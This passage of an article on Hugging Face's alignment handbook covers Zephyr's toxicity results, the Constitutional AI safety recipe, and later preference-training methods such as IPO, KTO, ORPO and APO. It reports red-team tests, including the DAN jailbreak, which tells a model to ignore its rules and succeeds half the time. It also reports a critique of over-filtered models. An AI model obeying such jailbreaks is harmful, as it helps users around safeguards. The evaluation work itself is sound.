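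### How unsafe Zephyr is

None of these scores measure safety, which the H4 team had set aside. Removing the training data's built-in alignment raised the MT-Bench score, according to Hugging Face's model card. A copy of the card on the page of a compressed version, Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-beta-5.0bpw-exl2*, has an extra line stating that people should use Zephyr only for education and research. The official card doesn't have that line.

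In an example from the paper, the SFT model was asked to write a scam text message and wrote one that requested bank details. The DPO model did the same, then added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes. Tunstall and colleagues suggest that adding red-teaming examples (prompts written to provoke harmful answers) to the DPO data would probably help.

Ivison and colleagues measured one kind of harm with ToxiGen, a set of prompts designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups. They used 500 prompts per group, and a separate classifier decided whether each reply was toxic. These are some of the results:

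| Model | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base model) | 77.3% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 64.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 27.7% |
| Tülu 2 7B (SFT only) | 7.0% |
| Tülu 2+DPO 7B | 0.5% |
| Llama2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B | 0.0% |

Zephyr's ToxiGen result is much closer to a base model's than to those of the other chat models. DPO on UltraFeedback is unlikely to be the cause, because the same data and settings reduced Tülu 2's rate from 7.0% to 0.5%. The remaining candidates are Zephyr's SFT data and its base model, Mistral-7B. On Interconnects, Lambert blames the filter that removed refusals and evasive replies from the UltraChat data. That explanation fits the model card, but no one has tested it by training Zephyr on unfiltered data and running ToxiGen on the result.

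Lambert argues that a rate below 0.5% almost surely means too much filtering, since even OpenAI's cautious models don't go that low, and critics had already mocked Llama 2 for excessive training of this kind. Lambert would release the model whatever its ToxiGen score and put the filters in the product built on it. That works for a company that runs its own chat service, but anyone who downloads the model can use it without filters.

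UltraFeedback's labels do little for safety by themselves. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, re-scored 500 random pairs with reward models. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with the dataset about the better answer in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed in only 45.2%, slightly below chance (p = 0.033). *Helpful or Safe?* interprets this as a trade-off in the labels that favors helpfulness. The result would also be expected if most of the 500 prompts had nothing to do with safety, because the safety scorer would then have little basis for choosing between answers. Either way, developers can't rely on these labels to teach a model what to refuse.

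### The handbook's answer: Constitutional AI

Hugging Face's Constitutional AI recipe trains models for safety. It adapts a method from Anthropic, as the team explains in *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). The developer only has to write the principles, known as the constitution, so they don't need to pay people to label harmful answers.

The team started with Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was helpful and had few guardrails, and about 42,600 red-teaming prompts from an Anthropic dataset. For each prompt, they did the following:

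1. They had the model answer. Asked how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store, it began with advice on choosing which phone to take.
2. They asked it to criticize its answer according to one of the principles, for example whether the answer was illegal or dangerous.
3. They asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content.

Half of the prompts and their rewritten answers became SFT data. The other half became preference pairs, with the rewritten answer as chosen and the original as rejected. The model sometimes failed to identify a harmful answer, and its rewrites could start with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", so the team had to include worked examples in the prompt.

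They then fine-tuned the Mistral-7B base model on a mix of this safety data and UltraChat, and applied DPO. The safety data didn't make the model less helpful. When it made up 15% of the mix, the SFT model's MT-Bench score rose from about 6.25 to 6.38, probably because Mistral-7B-Instruct, itself a strong model, had written the new answers. Scores after DPO varied more, with no sign of a significant drop.

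The team tested safety with ten harmful prompts held out of training and counted how often the model avoided an undesirable answer. They repeated the test with a system prompt in which they asked the model to behave safely, and with "DAN", a well-known jailbreak in which the user tells the model to ignore its rules. The baseline model was trained with SFT and DPO but without the safety data.

| Model | No extra prompt | Safety prompt | DAN | Both |
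|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Constitutional AI, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |

The large improvement over the baseline came entirely from SFT, since DPO didn't change any of the four counts. But the test used only ten prompts, drawn from the same collection as the training prompts, so it is weak evidence about how the models handle other kinds of harmful request. The old jailbreak still worked half the time. Hugging Face reasonably calls this part of the work a "vibes based evaluation".

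The principles are easy to change. The team rewrote two of them to make the model refuse harmful requests sarcastically, in the style of xAI's Grok. After SFT and DPO, this model resisted DAN in nine cases out of ten, but the team found it too snarky and recommended the SFT version. *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face* (Moodley and Kapros, 2025) describes using the recipe to test other constitutions in a one-month project, at four or five hours a week. *contextual constitutional ai*, a LessWrong post, describes a smaller experiment that used 3,000 of the team's red-teaming prompts for each stage.

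The Constitutional AI recipe is separate from the Zephyr one, and the team didn't retrain Zephyr-7B-β with the Constitutional AI data. Anyone who wants a safer Zephyr has to add that data to the SFT mix.

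## Adapting the recipe: what others built and how later recipes differ

### Why DPO took months to catch on

DPO drew wide attention only when Zephyr came out in October 2023, five months after DPO's publication. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert says people first had to find suitable data and lower learning rates. Zephyr's learning rate of 5e-7 was 600 times lower than the usual default of about 3e-4, and Lambert writes on Interconnects that it is low enough to confuse many practitioners.

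Lambert co-wrote the Zephyr paper, so he is explaining his own project's success. His explanation is plausible, but Zephyr combined the low learning rate with new data, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more. He suspects that something about UltraFeedback also helps DPO. The UltraFeedback paper dates from October 2023, so for most of the delay other groups couldn't have used the dataset even with the right learning rate.

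The best evidence that the settings work beyond Zephyr is Tülu 2, which Lambert also worked on, at the Allen Institute for AI. His team copied Zephyr's DPO settings for a model with 70 billion parameters, ten times Zephyr's size, and the first run succeeded, which he says on Interconnects had never happened to him before. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by five points in the first epoch, four in the second, and only marginally in the third. The run took several weeks and the team did it only once, so they couldn't test whether other settings would have done better.

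### What the handbook contributed

The Tülu 2 team used Zephyr's settings but ran DPO with their own code instead of the handbook's scripts. They wrote the code in JAX, a numerical computing library from Google.

Stanford researchers invented DPO, Mistral supplied the base model, and a group at Tsinghua University made both UltraChat and UltraFeedback. Hugging Face's H4 team cleaned the data, found settings that worked, and published everything in a form others could run.

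It is hard to say how much the base model, the data and DPO each contributed to Zephyr's quality. Lambert thinks Mistral-7B is almost certainly a better base than Llama 2 at this size. Yet the 7B version of Tülu 2, built on Llama 2 with Zephyr's DPO settings, nearly matched Zephyr on AlpacaEval, so the DPO stage doesn't depend on Mistral. The two models also used different SFT data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the base model. Lambert argues that the preference algorithm matters far less than the initial model and the data. If he is right, the handbook's main contribution was to make a good model and good data easy to combine.

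### Phoenix, a German version

Other groups could therefore reuse the settings for another language. Uhlig, Schacht and Kamath Barkur at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences did this for German in *Phoenix* (2024). They started from a version of Mistral-7B that another group had trained further on German text, then followed the handbook's two stages.

The main obstacle was data. UltraChat and Argilla's corrected UltraFeedback together have more than 1.5 billion characters, and the team estimated that a commercial translation service would charge over €30,000. Instead, they ran ALMA, an open translation model from Microsoft, on one of the university's GPUs for about €30. Renting a GPU would have brought the cost to about €300.

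They trained with DPO for one epoch instead of Zephyr's original three, because the Zephyr paper showed little gain from the extra epochs. Phoenix beat LeoLM-Mistral-7B-Chat, an earlier German chat model with the same base, on three German tests:

| Test | LeoLM-Mistral-7B-Chat | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 38.3% | 44.3% |
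| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 38.9% | 39.5% |

Phoenix averaged 5.78 on a German MT-Bench, with 7.9 for roleplay but only 2.5 for coding. Uhlig and colleagues published no scores for the model after SFT alone, so the improvement over LeoLM may come from the translated dialogues, with little contribution from DPO. Phoenix shows that a small university group could adapt the recipe cheaply if a base model already existed in its language.

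### Research that starts from the handbook

Researchers also use the handbook to test new training methods. Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), used the handbook's code for its DPO experiments. Jiang's method, DPO-BMC, has another language model edit each rejected answer just enough to fix it. The edited answer becomes the chosen one, and the loss gives extra weight to the words that changed.

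Jiang measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 instead of text-davinci-003. The usual score is a length-controlled win rate, which reduces the judge's bias toward long answers. With Mistral-7B as the base, SFT alone scored 8.1%, DPO 15.1% and DPO-BMC 20.8%.

Jiang ran all the preference methods in the same codebase and searched for good settings for each one separately. This makes the gap between DPO and DPO-BMC much more informative than a comparison of scores from separate papers. In these searches, a single epoch worked best for every method, which supports the handbook's revised recipe.

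A shared starting point can also mislead. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared two sources of preference pairs. One was UltraFeedback, whose answers come from other models. The other was on-policy data, for which the model in training writes the answers itself. A small preference model called PairRM labeled both sets, so that the labels reflected the same preferences. The team ran DPO on three models, including the handbook's SFT checkpoint for Zephyr, and got these length-controlled win rates:

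| Starting model | Before DPO | DPO on UltraFeedback's answers | DPO on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr's SFT model | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, after SFT on UltraChat | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

UltraFeedback's answers worked better than the model's own answers for Zephyr's SFT checkpoint but worse for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so testing only one of the models would have been misleading. The difference probably comes from their earlier training, since Llama 3 had already been through preference training and Zephyr's checkpoint had not. After one round of DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr also did better with its own answers. A second round on them raised its score to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback.

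Sun and colleagues explain this as two stages of learning, in which a model needs varied answers early in preference training and good answers later. To tell which stage a model is in, they propose having the preference model compare the model's own answers with those in the dataset, then training on whichever set wins more often. This test takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of DPO. It was right for Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and for the model after a round on UltraFeedback, but wrong for the model after a round on Zephyr's own answers.

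Scores from different papers aren't interchangeable, even when the models share a starting point. Jiang's SFT model and the checkpoint that Sun and colleagues used both scored 8.1%, but DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts raised the first to 15.1% and the second to 20.8%. The PairRM labels may explain part of the gap.

### DPO, IPO and KTO

The H4 team's own comparison of methods, from January 2024, tested DPO against two alternatives. Identity preference optimization (IPO) aims to reduce overfitting. DPO's loss always falls as the margin grows, so the model gains from pushing the two answers ever further apart. IPO sets a target instead:

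loss = (Δ − 1/(2β))²

Here Δ is log(π/π_ref) for the chosen answer minus log(π/π_ref) for the rejected one. The target for Δ is 5 when β = 0.1 and 50 when β = 0.01, and the loss rises again if Δ exceeds the target.

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) is named after two psychologists who found that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. According to the documentation of Ludwig, a machine-learning toolkit, someone only has to mark each answer as desirable or undesirable, rather than pair a preferred answer with a rejected one, so a developer can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from a chat service.

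According to the handbook's page *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, the team tried ten values of β: 0.01, then 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They ran all three methods with each value on Zephyr's SFT model, using UltraFeedback, and on another chat model, OpenHermes-2.5, using pairs from the OpenOrca dataset. That makes 60 training runs. They included 0.01 because they had found that such small values can work well in some configurations. The revised Zephyr recipe also uses 0.01.

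The comparison has two weaknesses. The team used the same learning rate for every method, although each may need a different one. Their script also used a version of KTO for paired data, so the comparison doesn't test how well KTO works with unpaired feedback, which is its main attraction.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched more thoroughly, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, then tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. DPO won 19.0% of its comparisons and IPO 19.1%, with a margin of error of nearly two points, so someone using the handbook's data has little reason to choose IPO over DPO.

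### ORPO and the case for two stages

Zephyr 141B was a larger departure from the original recipe because the team trained it in a single stage with ORPO. The loss has two terms:

loss = −log p(y_c) − λ log σ( log odds(y_c) − log odds(y_r) )

In this formula, p is the answer's average probability per token (the geometric mean), odds means p/(1 − p), and λ sets the weight of the preference term. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer. If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.25 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 1/3, the preference term is −log 0.75, or 0.29, and the SFT term is 0.69.

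ORPO needs no reference model. For a model with 141 billion parameters, this saves the 282 GB that a frozen copy would take up at two bytes per parameter, though computing DPO's reference probabilities in advance also avoids most of that memory use.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether merging the stages costs quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in several ways and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

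| Starting model | Second-stage or only loss | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | ORPO with its SFT term (the original method) | 14.8% |
| SFT model | ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% |
| SFT model | ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4% |

The standard errors are below one point, so the advantage of the two-stage versions is clear. Adding an SFT stage wasn't enough by itself, as the second row shows. ORPO improved only when the team also removed the SFT term from the preference stage, and it then did about as well as DPO. The team tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the result might not hold for one the size of Zephyr 141B. For models near Zephyr-7B's size, though, it favors the handbook's original two stages.

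The SFT stage can also be much shorter. In the same study, models fine-tuned on only 10% of the roughly 208,000 UltraChat dialogues and then given preference training reached at least 95% of the score of models that went through the same process with all the dialogues. Someone with little computing time could therefore start with about 20,000 dialogues.

StarChat2 15B, the coding assistant, kept the two stages and changed the data, with about three parts code and mathematics to one part chat.

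### SmolLM3

The handbook's latest recipe, for SmolLM3-3B, has more stages than Zephyr's. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes how the team trained the model after pretraining it and extending it to longer texts. Users turn the model's reasoning on or off by putting `/think` or `/no_think` in the system prompt.

In **reasoning mid-training**, the team trained the model on 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning, much of it from DeepSeek's R1 model, in four passes that totaled about 140 billion tokens. This was meant to teach reasoning in general before any work on particular tasks. This stage alone used almost 500 times as many tokens as Zephyr's whole SFT run, which used about 286 million (139,520 sequences of 2,048).

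**SFT.** The next dataset had 1 billion tokens of direct answers and 0.8 billion tokens of answers with reasoning. The team couldn't find enough examples with reasoning for some kinds of prompt, such as everyday conversation, so they generated them with a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They trained for four epochs.

**Anchored preference optimization (APO).** This variant of DPO addresses a weakness visible in the Zephyr training logs, where even the chosen answers became less likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues give the loss for one version, APO-Zero:

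loss = −σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] ) + σ( β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

The APO-Zero loss has a separate term for each answer, so making the chosen answer more likely than it was under the reference model improves that answer's term, whatever happens to the rejected one. The final average rewards in the Zephyr QLoRA log were −0.861 for chosen answers and −1.525 for rejected ones. If they had been 0 and −0.664, the margin and DPO's loss would be the same, but the APO-Zero loss would fall from −0.118 to −0.160.

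Hugging Face reports that APO did better than the alternatives in internal tests, but hasn't given the scores. The Arena-Hard results from Gorbatovski and colleagues don't support a general advantage for APO. APO-Zero won 17.3% of comparisons and DPO won 19.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Their tests used a different model and different data, so APO may still have been the better choice for SmolLM3.

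The preference data also changed. For prompts that call for reasoning, the team took the chosen answer from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. This replaces GPT-4's ratings with the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. It also makes the gap between the two answers wider than in Zephyr, which picked the rejected answer at random. The assumption will sometimes be wrong, but the method is cheap and doesn't need a judge.

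**Model merging.** After APO, the model did better at mathematics, coding and chat but worse on RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts. The team traced the loss mainly to the reasoning mid-training, though APO's training examples, which had at most 24,000 tokens, may have contributed. They averaged the parameters of several APO checkpoints, then mixed the result (weight 0.9) with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long texts (weight 0.1). This restored the base model's RULER score for texts of up to 128,000 tokens without more training.

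The finished model scored 9.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, when it answered directly and 36.7% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, from 15.2% to 30.0%. These comparisons measure the benefit of reasoning before answering, but they don't measure how much each training stage contributed.

### The recipe in 2026

SmolLM3's developers used no reinforcement learning, which is unusual among recent reasoning models. *llm post training*, an August 2026 slide deck from Argonne National Laboratory, contrasts SmolLM3's recipe with that of Nvidia's Nemotron 3. Nvidia's team followed SFT with RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests.

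Reinforcement learning gives the model feedback on its current mistakes, unlike DPO on a fixed dataset. Lambert cites several studies in which reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO. Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that a developer can get part of this benefit with DPO by having the model write new answers between training rounds.

Later recipes still use DPO as one stage among several. In his course, Lambert lists Olmo 3, an open model from November 2025 whose developers applied DPO to reasoning examples. Liquid AI used a version of DPO for LFM2 before a final round of RLVR, and Nemotron 3 had a stage that combined DPO with a related method. Lambert thinks DPO leads to a good model but not the best one, and that most large labs have the resources for methods that can produce better models. A small team without the engineers to run reinforcement learning has more reason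 to use DPO.

Developers of open models still have trouble reproducing reasoning models. When SmolLM3 came out, Hugging Face wrote that the community lacked fully open recipes, with public data, for models that can both reason and answer directly. Most existing methods relied on complex reinforcement learning and private datasets. Hugging Face intended SmolLM3's recipe to fill that gap. Its *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) also criticizes published research in general for usually covering what worked and leaving out failed runs and bugs.

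Pluralis, an AI research company, has since adopted the SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 recipes in a project to run a full post-training pipeline on a single machine. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* lists four typical stages: mid-training, SFT, preference optimization with DPO or APO, and reinforcement learning on difficult reasoning tasks. The handbook has scripts for the first three, but reinforcement learning requires another tool.
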